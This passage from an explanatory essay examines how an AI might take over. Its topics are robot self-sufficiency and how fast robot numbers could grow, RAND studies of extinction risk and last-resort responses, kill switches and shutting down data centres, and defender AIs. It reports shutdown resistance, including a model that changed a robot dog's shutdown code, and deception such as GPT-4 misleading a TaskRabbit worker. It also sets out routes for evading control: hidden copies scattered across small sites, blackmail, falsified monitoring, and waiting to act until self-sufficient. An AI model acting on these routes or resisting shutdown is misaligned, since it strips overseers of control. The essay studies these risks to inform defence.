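Robots will therefore probably take over looking after the servers first. Most of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess work elsewhere, in places not designed for machines. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect fibre, or work at a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at that mine, but somebody would still have to be there for the rest. If AI now depends on 30 million people and machines took over 99 per cent of their work, AI would still need 300,000 people, scattered around the world.

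### Keeping people at work

The simplest answer to the objection is that an AI could keep the workers. It might pay, deceive or threaten them. It might not have to do anything to keep the people who already run power stations and chip factories, as long as their employers stay in business. They work for wages, and few know or ask who uses the electricity.

An AI could also hire people for new tasks, as Amodei suggests. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting. An AI could also deceive workers, as GPT-4 did in a test that OpenAI described in 2023. The model got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and falsely told the worker that it had poor eyesight. A commenter on Lee's essay pointed out that warehouse staff already pick and pack whatever appears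 on the computer's orders, so an AI that controlled the computer could send goods anywhere without recruiting anyone.

These methods suit small, separate tasks. Building an army or a chip factory with hired labour would be much harder to hide. Lee asked in the comments what an AI would do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops around the world could make small arms in secret, but Lee doubts they could produce the heavy equipment needed to win a war.

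His argument is strong against a secret arms industry but weaker if the AI works openly for a company or government that wants the factory, because the permits are then real and the workers have nothing to report.

Threats might work on a few key people, for example if an AI found something in their email to blackmail them with, but they are a poor way to run an industry. A technician who hates the employer can make a repair that fails a month later, and an AI that couldn't do the repair itself might also struggle to check it. Captive workers also need food, medicine and housing, so an AI that kept only its own tens of millions of workers would soon need farmers, doctors and builders too.

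Cotra describes an arrangement in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do at every step. They would need no expertise, so the AI could replace anyone who left. She asked Lee whether a thousand such people might be enough. He thought it would take tens of millions, but agreed that this kind of society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He also doubted that people would put up with it. The number matters for takeover because an AI could find volunteers or coerce people if it needed only a few thousand, but would need the cooperation of whole countries if it needed millions.

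### Living off what already exists

An AI might instead lose its human workers and try to survive on existing equipment until robots could replace the workers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems, and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure permanently disabled a server, 54 to 78 per cent of the servers would still work after a year. Only a tenth would still work after almost four years at 5 per cent a month, or after nine and a half years at 2 per cent.

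Having fewer servers would not necessarily reduce the number of copies. Cotra suggests that AIs could train smaller versions of themselves or make their software more efficient, at least until those improvements ran out. They could also switch most of the chips off and keep them as spares, since idle chips probably last much longer. A modest solar farm with batteries could power a small group of surviving copies, since a thousand long-running instances of Kimi K3 would need 2.7 megawatts.

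The large data centres would have trouble much earlier, because the grid needs constant attention. Gas-fired power stations stop when their fuel supply is cut off. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more without new fuel, but it shuts itself down if its connection to the grid becomes unstable. Storms also bring down power lines. Within weeks, most of the AIs' hardware would probably be without power, and only sites with their own supply would keep running.

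The AIs would then have only as long as their robots lasted. They would have at most about 100,000 humanoids, and Lee doubts that today's machines are durable enough. He gives the example of a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The AIs would have to learn to repair robots with robots before too many broke, then restore a power supply, and eventually make chips. With no human opponents and plenty of spare parts, this might not be impossible, but an AI with any alternative would be reckless to try it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, proposes a safer order, in which the AI secretly gains power in one country, builds its robots there over about a year, and only then attacks the rest of the world. The post says chip factories would be the main difficulty, and acknowledges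 that other countries might notice the construction and attack before it was complete.

### Waiting for people to automate the work

In the third reply, from *AI 2027*, the AI waits while people build the robots. Cotra thinks companies will want to automate the whole chain as soon as AI can do the work. AI companies already need more chips than TSMC can make, and countries that want their own chip factories lack trained staff. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but is unsure that robots would help much, because chip factories have presumably automated most of their routine work already and keep the remaining staff for when something breaks.

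Cotra's later post on Planned Obsolescence describes three milestones toward full automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep producing something without any people, however slowly. Farming is far from this point, because tractors have greatly increased harvests but would stop if all the farmers disappeared. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow an industry down more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the industry would speed up if the people left. Cotra says that AI systems that had reached supremacy in making chips, power and robots could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

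Adequacy is the milestone that matters for the dependence objection, but it may be hard to recognise. No company will send all its workers home to test whether the machines can manage without them. An AI planning a takeover couldn't run that test either without revealing itself, and a mistake could be fatal to it. It would therefore have a reason to wait until well after it could probably survive alone.

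Lee expects that point to come late. He thinks it will usually be cheaper to pair a specialised robot with a person who carries the parts over and fixes the machine than to build a humanoid that can do both jobs. Production could then grow for decades while people remained essential. One of his readers suggested keeping people essential by banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers. Another proposed allowing repair robots only if people on site controlled them, with at most ten robots per person. The first reader objected that inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden internet connection than skilful hands.

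Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may replace it or discover its plans. The risk depends largely on how quickly the robots arrive.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly physical production could grow once AI can direct it. They call it a rough note and have limited confidence in its methods. They expect physical growth to begin after AI has sped up its own research, and to go more slowly at first. Copying a trained model is quick, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even if someone invented a perfect one tomorrow.

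In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by about ten. They assume that good instructions would make the average worker twice as productive, that better planning would make firms three times as productive, and that office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the amount of manual labour. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round down. The first two gains probably overlap, though, since some firms are more productive partly because they have better workers.

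In the second stage, robots gradually replace those workers, until factories can make more robots and factories without people. A large collection of machines would make parts for one another, rather than each robot copying itself. In the third stage, very small machines do the building, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do. Nobody has built general-purpose machines of this kind, but the earlier stages don't depend on them.

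The important number for the second stage is the time it takes the number of robots to double. The world's most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run it.

One method asks how long factories take to produce their own value. American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value that year. If all of that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in

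5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. Their calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect that to matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. They arrive at about a year or less.

The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and was twice as productive in each, would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

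100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

That price assumes existing factories make the robot. Doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the paid engineers and managers. They conclude in the main text that doubling would take on the order of a year, but in an appendix they put it at a few years.

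The factory calculation covers only manufacturing, but a self-sufficient economy also needs mines, railways and power stations, which tend to require more equipment for each dollar of output. The humanoid calculation uses today's wages, but the hundred-millionth robot would do less valuable work than the first unless there were also far more tools and factories for it to work with. Neither method subtracts robots that wear out. If factories made as many robots in a year as already existed, but each robot lasted only a year, the total would not grow. If a fifth wore out each year, the total would double in 14 months, compared with 12 if none wore out. This is why Lee emphasizes repairs so much.

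Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs have halved after a fixed number of doublings in total production, usually between one and ten. They guess one to five for robots. When robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. If the number of robots at first doubles once a year, and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. If this pattern continued, all later doublings would also happen within six years of the start.

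That is physically impossible, so something else would have to stop the growth. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the likely limit on how fast machines could double. In a more recent Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. The 2025 note's method is useful for showing that growth might accelerate, but it is little help in estimating how far, because its most optimistic learning rate gives a doubling time of less than a second.

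### Materials, energy, factories and testing

Davidson and Hadshar don't expect raw materials to stop the growth, since people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. The bulk materials for a billion humanoids would be easy to find. At 60 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3 per cent of the world's annual steel production. Specific materials could be scarcer. If each robot needed 2 kilograms of rare-earth magnets for its motors, a billion would use up roughly seven or eight years of current world magnet production. Past shortages have usually had decades to ease, and new mines often take more than ten years to open. Substitutes may therefore arrive too late for an economy that doubles every year, even if they would have come in time for one growing at 3 per cent a year.

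Energy sets the final limit on the number of robots in their calculation. If robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed as little power as a human body, the planet could support about 100 trillion of them. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover at least a quarter of the Earth's surface to supply that much power.

Energy would become a problem much earlier than that. Suppose a humanoid uses 500 watts on average. In the factory system described earlier, eight GPUs served 64 robots, so at 2 kilowatts per GPU, computing would add 250 watts per robot. A billion robots would then need 750 gigawatts, about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates. After two more doublings, they would need nearly all of it. The robots could build power stations, but that would take labour and materials away from building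 more robots.

Factories may be the tightest limit. Davidson and Hadshar concede that if one essential type of equipment improves more slowly than robots do, it could hold back everything else. Chip factories are an obvious candidate because they take years to build and depend on some of the most complicated machines in the world. If the number of robot bodies doubled every year but the supply of chips doubled only every three years, there would soon be too few chips to control the new robots.

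The last objection is that new machines need testing, however fast their designers think. In a discussion under another essay on Understanding AI, one participant argued that simulation can't fully replace testing because it relies on simplifying assumptions that only a real test can check. Another replied that engineers can get a skyscraper right at the first attempt because they have good models and a great deal of past data.

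The skyscraper is a fair example, but its engineers use steel and concrete that other people have tested for more than a century. An AI that copied existing factories would also benefit from earlier testing, while one that wanted to double its number of robots every few weeks would need untried designs.

### From 82,000 humanoids to a billion

The number of doublings needed to get from one total to another is the base-two logarithm of their ratio. If manufacturers ship 82,000 humanoids in 2026, as the higher forecast has it, reaching a billion would take

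log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 82,000) ≈ 13.6 doublings.

At one doubling a year, that is 13.6 years. At one every three months, it is 3.4 years.

An AI might not need a billion robots. If tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, 20 million robots that were as capable as those people and worked longer hours might replace them. Reaching that number would take only about eight doublings. The table gives the time for both totals, including cases in which growth speeds up as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

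| Pace of doubling | Years to 20 million | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years, like solar panels or electric cars | 16 | 27 |
| Every year | 7.9 | 13.6 |
| Every six months | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Every three months | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Every year at first, twice as fast after every five doublings | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Every year at first, twice as fast after every three doublings | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The assumed growth rate therefore matters much more than the target. Raising the target from 20 million robots to a billion adds less than a year and a half if the number of robots doubles every three months, but eleven years if it doubles every two years.

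Current growth looks closer to the fast rows. Humanoid shipments grew about sixfold in 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 are four to five and a half times the 2025 figure. But shipments are still small, and the conditions that let them grow this quickly may not last. Most humanoids still go into entertainment, research and data collection, and those customers will eventually have enough. The manufacturers can also buy motors, batteries and chips from suppliers that serve much larger industries, because humanoid orders are still a very small share of those suppliers' sales.

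Neither advantage would last through thirteen doublings. The last doubling alone would add 500 million robots. To build them in three months, factories would have to make robots more than twenty times as fast as the world now makes cars, and the supply of parts would have to grow just as quickly.

Industrial robots are an established market, and at the 9 per cent growth of 2025, their number doubles in about eight years. Delivery robots have also taken time to spread. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no technical breakthrough. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee attributes this to some mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits.

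Cotra answers that humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough, and that this could change quickly. If she is right, demand could jump when better models arrive, and the first few million robots might follow quickly. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would convince him he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra said that if robots' general abilities stopped improving over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer.

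## Whether people could stop an attempt

While an AI waited for robots to replace its human workers, those workers could find out what it was doing and fight back. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published two studies in 2025 that help show how such a fight might go. One examined whether an AI could kill everyone, and the other examined what the United States could do about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world.

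### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, worked on *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they considered only whether an AI could kill every human, regardless of whether it would try. They tried to disprove their hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

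Nuclear weapons didn't meet that standard. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, since there are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. Disease was harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction.

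The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that this was "a true extinction threat", though the team found it unclear what an AI would contribute. Somebody would have to produce a vast quantity of these gases without other countries noticing.

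According to the RAND team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, controlled key physical systems such as weapons or factories, could persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and could keep running without human maintainers. They think the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. In the disease scenario, for example, the deaths would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that today's AI runs on, and the AI would still have to find the survivors.

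Taking control is easier than causing extinction, because the AI wouldn't have to find every remote village. If an AI had working factories and robots and only 800,000 scattered people survived, it would have taken over the world, even though it would have failed to cause extinction by RAND's standard. An AI could also take control without mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people might live on in material comfort but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future.

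The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that loss of control would come first and would make extinction easy. An AI in control could take as long as it liked, and could order some people to kill others. This answers the point about isolated communities well, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control. An AI that still needed human workers would also be killing the people who maintained it. RAND's findings are therefore stronger evidence against a sudden attack, like Sable's in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, than against the slow takeover in *AI 2027*, where robots can do the work before the killing starts.

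### Last-resort responses

In the other study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer assumed that an AI had spread or was about to spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic danger. He chose responses that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

| Response | Expected effect | Damage to people | Why it might fail |
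|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Disable computers, communications and power grids | Long power cuts, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings shield equipment, and the AI might recover from backups |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Disruption to payments, emergency services, industry and armed forces | The internet has too many routes and owners, and existing copies would keep running |
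| "Digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up computing power | Deprive the AI of computing power | Other users' computers slow down or stop | The AI might learn to remove them |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Find and delete the AI's copies | The hunter might itself escape control | Limits that keep it safe might make it too weak |

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could affect whole countries within moments, but each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail. Other nuclear powers would have trouble telling the attack from a first strike. Vermeer adds that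 the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. That seems unlikely, since hospitals and water pumps are generally less well protected than data centres.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but also very hard. The network has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Cutting the most important ones would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through over private links and satellites.

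The government could instead target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to help them organise the search. A shutdown would hamper an AI most if it steered robots from distant data centres or paid people online.

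Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and pulses only if everything else has failed. But these responses could interfere with each other. A hunter that travels over the internet can't follow the AI's copies once the internet is down, and a pulse might destroy the hunter's computers too. He concludes that none of these responses is likely to be reliable. Governments that had planned together beforehand could rely more on local measures, which his study deliberately left out.

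### Switching off a data centre

The local measures are much more ordinary. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists them from least to most disruptive. Staff first have to notice the problem. They can then disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its passwords, and the developer can shut down the model. If that isn't enough, the data centre's operator can switch off the building, the authorities can order network companies to cut it off, or a utility can disconnect its electricity.

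Each measure has a different weakness. The AI may have passwords nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers the developer doesn't control. The operator may refuse to act, and one overlooked network connection may keep the AI online.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a medium-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false records of its activity. The developer can't switch the agent off because the licence included no control over adapted versions. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a case like this, where the AI is moderately dangerous and runs in a place people can identify. In a greater emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

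Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power quickly, so if the companies refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. PJM, the country's biggest grid operator, told Reuters in August 2026 that it had no authority to curtail power to data centres, according to a report quoted on Slashdot. It was proposing to make data centres switch to their own generators during power shortages, but that would leave the computers running.

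Even if officials had the authority, backup power would usually delay a shutdown by a day or two. It kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The delay matters much less if people can enter the building, because they can also turn off the generators and the servers. Cutting the power from outside is mainly useful when the operator won't let people in or the AI controls the doors.

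Politicians have begun to propose "kill switches" for AI. President Trump said that people "always have something to stop them", as Scribner reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). California's governor and several members of Congress want to develop or require such switches, while the British government rejected calls for one, as Hale reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

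*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes many possible interventions, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre. Whoever gives the order has to know where the trouble comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who can carry it out. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to implement the decision.

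A robot's stop button helps only if someone can reach it, and *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for overseeing them. The paper also points out that if robots take over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore power and water after an attack. Switching the robots off would then stop the damage but also remove the workers needed to repair it. The paper recommends designing robots for specialised jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, so that one hijacked fleet could do less damage.

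### A few known sites or many hidden ones

An AI that runs only in its developer's data centres is fairly easy to stop if people agree to do it. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and suggests that a hostile AI would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Who controls the sites matters more than how many there are. A developer can order a shutdown at ten of its own sites, but it can't recall a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. An AI with closed weights would first have to get them onto servers its developer doesn't control, which no model did in the 2026 incidents.

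If the AI succeeded, it could hide in small sites. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could run a dangerous AI to be more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. By the earlier estimate, a thousand long-running instances of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need 167 eight-chip machines. If the AI put each machine in a different building, no single machine's electricity use would be likely to attract attention.

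Suppose investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each machine, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 167 is only about 1 in 5,000. On average they would miss about eight, enough to run some 50 instances. They would not have eradicated the AI, but they would have cut its workforce to a twentieth and given it a strong reason to stay hidden.

Whether the survivors could recover depends on how fast they spread and how quickly people find them. If each machine gains control of one more every ten days, and investigators find each machine after five days on average, each produces half a replacement and the AI dies out. If finding a machine takes twenty days, each produces two replacements and the number of machines grows. Colgan and colleagues similarly say that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people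 can detect it and order a shutdown.

Stopping every copy of the AI might not end the attack. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Contractors might keep building what the AI had ordered, and other software might keep acting on its instructions.

### Noticing the attack and deciding to act

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that people may find it easier to switch off AI agents than to notice misbehaviour and decide to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice its agents' misbehaviour but less than an hour to stop it. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs but let the tests continue.

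RAND explored the decision in four two-hour games, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a massive cyberattack whose source was unknown. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems. The scenario also involved robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

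The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. For example, a military threat might deter a government, but it would do little to deter an AI and could start a war with a country that had done nothing. Participants also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, including robots, but said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out.

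Four games can't predict what a real government would do, but they were easier than reality in one respect, because the organisers told the players who was responsible. A real AI could plant evidence against someone else. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring they rely on. The AI might therefore make several safeguards fail together, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent.

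Dependence on AI makes it harder to decide on a shutdown, even when the evidence is good. Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion of damage, and a shutdown would prevent all of it but cost $10 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the attack is real is more than 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. If the economy comes to rely so heavily on the AI that a shutdown costs $100 billion, the chance has to be more than 50 per cent. Officials would wait for much stronger evidence, which would give the AI more time.

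A permanent takeover would cost far more than $200 billion, so even a small chance of one would in principle justify an expensive shutdown. But whoever orders it would be blamed for a false alarm, and if the alarm was correct, the benefit might never be visible. The committee in *AI 2027* that votes to keep using Agent-4 faces a similar choice.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI but struggle to use them because it has no workable alternative to the AI. They suggest preserving human expertise and independent backup systems, and practising the switch to them. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, likewise advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt daily work around the world. Such preparations cost money every year and may never prove useful, so companies under competitive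 pressure will be tempted to skip them. But besides preventing disruption, they would make it easier for a government to turn the AI off, because a hospital, for example, could manage without it for a week.

### Other AIs as defenders

If people are too slow to detect an attack, other AI systems might do it for them. These systems could look for stolen weights, trace a hostile AI's copies, and repair security flaws before it found them. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI is an extreme version of this idea. He considers AI tools more promising than the other last-resort responses, though still highly speculative.

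The best argument that people could stop an attempt is that defenders could have far more hardware. An escaped AI would have to steal or rent its computers, while a defender could use whole data centres with their owners' consent. The thousand hidden instances described above would use 1,336 chips. Even allowing for differences between the chips, a defender with a data centre the size of the one at New Carlisle could have hundreds of times as much computing power.

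That advantage disappears if the hostile AI is already running in the developer's data centres. It would have most of the hardware, and it might also be the company's most capable system and the one in charge of security. The defenders would be older models or systems from other companies. People would also be relying on those systems not to side with the attacker, and the evidence on whether models cooperate with each other is mixed. A copy of the attacker's model might share its goals, and a model trained in a similar way might have the same blind spots.

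The 2026 incidents give some support to both sides. OpenAI says the monitors it had left switched off would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach. However, Anthropic's new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

To beat an AI that spreads in minutes, a defending AI might also need standing authority to enter and disable computers around the world without waiting for a human. An AI with that much access would itself be well placed to take over. Vermeer doubts that a defending AI could be both strong enough to win and limited enough to stay under human control, though he thinks its extra computing power might make up for the limits.

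Defenders may not always need to be stronger than the AI they are watching. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, weaker models help expose Agent-4 by reading its messages. People still control the computers at that point, which gives the weaker models an advantage they would not have against an AI that had already escaped.

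## How likely an attempt is, and how likely it is to succeed

Defences against a takeover matter only if an AI attempts one. Nobody has seen a full attempt, so estimates of the likelihood depend on theory and on experiments with much smaller acts of defiance.

### Why power is useful for many goals

A model would do better with more computers and money, and worse if someone switched it off, whether its task is to prove theorems, design a drug or run a company. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012.

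Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument that AI agents are likely to avoid shutdown into three steps. First, for a wide range of goals, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running. Second, agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep running. Third, this makes them likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this argument needs more premises before it supports fears of catastrophe. An AI may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on might help with one goal while harming another. The argument also covers situations in general, whereas the worry is about situations in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, including most that involve serving customers. An agent can also prefer to keep running but stop when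 asked, just as Thorstad's dog wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when asked.

Amodei describes a version based on training. A developer trains a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns that gaining power is generally useful and applies this lesson to the real world, which it treats as one more task. Amodei objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training seems mostly to select among these. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

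Amodei does accept a milder argument, which is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and as models become more capable, a few might threaten humanity. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players. The video-game example looks less far-fetched since Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it had wrongly concluded were simulated. Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so he has an interest in believing that the danger is manageable.

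*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the science-fiction example by training small models from scratch on collections of text that differed only in their material about AI. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios, including one based on Agent-4 designing its successor in *AI 2027*. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 51 per cent with extra documents about misbehaving AIs, 31 per cent with most text about AI removed, and 9 per cent with extra documents about well-behaved AIs.

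The harmful effect didn't appear in scenarios for which the researchers had written no extra documents, and after standard further training, the model trained on the bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Fiction about AI rebellions may therefore do some harm, but developers seem to have an easy remedy. The test is limited because the model only chose between two answers, which is very different from acting.

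### When an attempt would be worth making

Even an AI that wanted power might decide not to try to take it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that its choice would depend on its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and how well it could do without making an attempt. It might also dislike what it would have to do, such as lying or killing.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *S*, a failed one at *F* and its best peaceful alternative at *A*. Leaving aside any dislike of the methods, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than

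(*A* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*).

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed attempt at 0 and good behaviour at 60, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its developer is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, good behaviour may be worth only 5 points, and any chance above 5 per cent is enough. If the AI can get 98 points by co-operating with people, it should hardly ever take the risk. If it dislikes the necessary methods so much that using them takes away 20 points whatever the outcome, the threshold in the first case rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

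Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI catastrophe depend heavily on the assumption that takeover would be easy. An AI that was almost certain to succeed, and had many ways to do it, would need only a slight preference for more power to attempt a takeover. It could also choose a method that avoided anything it was unwilling to do. If takeover would not be easy, the details of the AI's motives matter much more.

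Whether an AI would attempt a takeover also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. An AI that only wants to fetch a cup of coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that. If the number of humanoid robots doubled every year, it would take about eight years to grow from 82,000 to 20 million. An AI that relied on that growth would have to care about results many years away, and its goals would have to survive repeated retraining or pass to its successors.

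The calculation also assumes that the AI estimates its chances well. The agents in the July incident spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. An AI that overestimates its chances might attack much too early, which could cause great harm but would also warn people.

### The robot dog and the shutdown button

Researchers have looked for early signs of such behaviour by trying to switch models off while they work. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* described one such test on a real robot. A language model was told to patrol a room using a robot dog, receiving pictures from the dog's camera and sending it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which, if pressed, would switch the robot off at its next action.

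When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the robot's shutdown code. This happened in 52 of 100 simulated trials and in 3 of 10 on the physical robot. Ten trials are too few to show that the model resisted less often on the physical robot, since the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

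The model controlling the dog may have interfered to finish its task rather than to protect itself, because a robot can't patrol once it has shut down.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this explanation using an earlier Palisade test that involved no robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it was told that requesting the next one would shut it down. It requested the next problem only 7 per cent of the time. When instructed in advance to accept shutdown, it did so 84 per cent of the time. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials, and it still did when told that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the problems were finished. A strong self-preservation drive should have led it to resist in at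 least one of those cases.

A reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will interfere with shutdown to finish a task. On this view, the effect of the clearer instructions shows only that today's models give more weight to instructions than to the reasons for disobeying them. One of the researchers answered that protecting one assignment is different from having learned to preserve oneself in general, and that the experiment gives no evidence of general self-preservation. That seems right, but protecting an assignment could be dangerous enough if the assignment is large and open-ended, because shutdown would interrupt it no matter when it happened.

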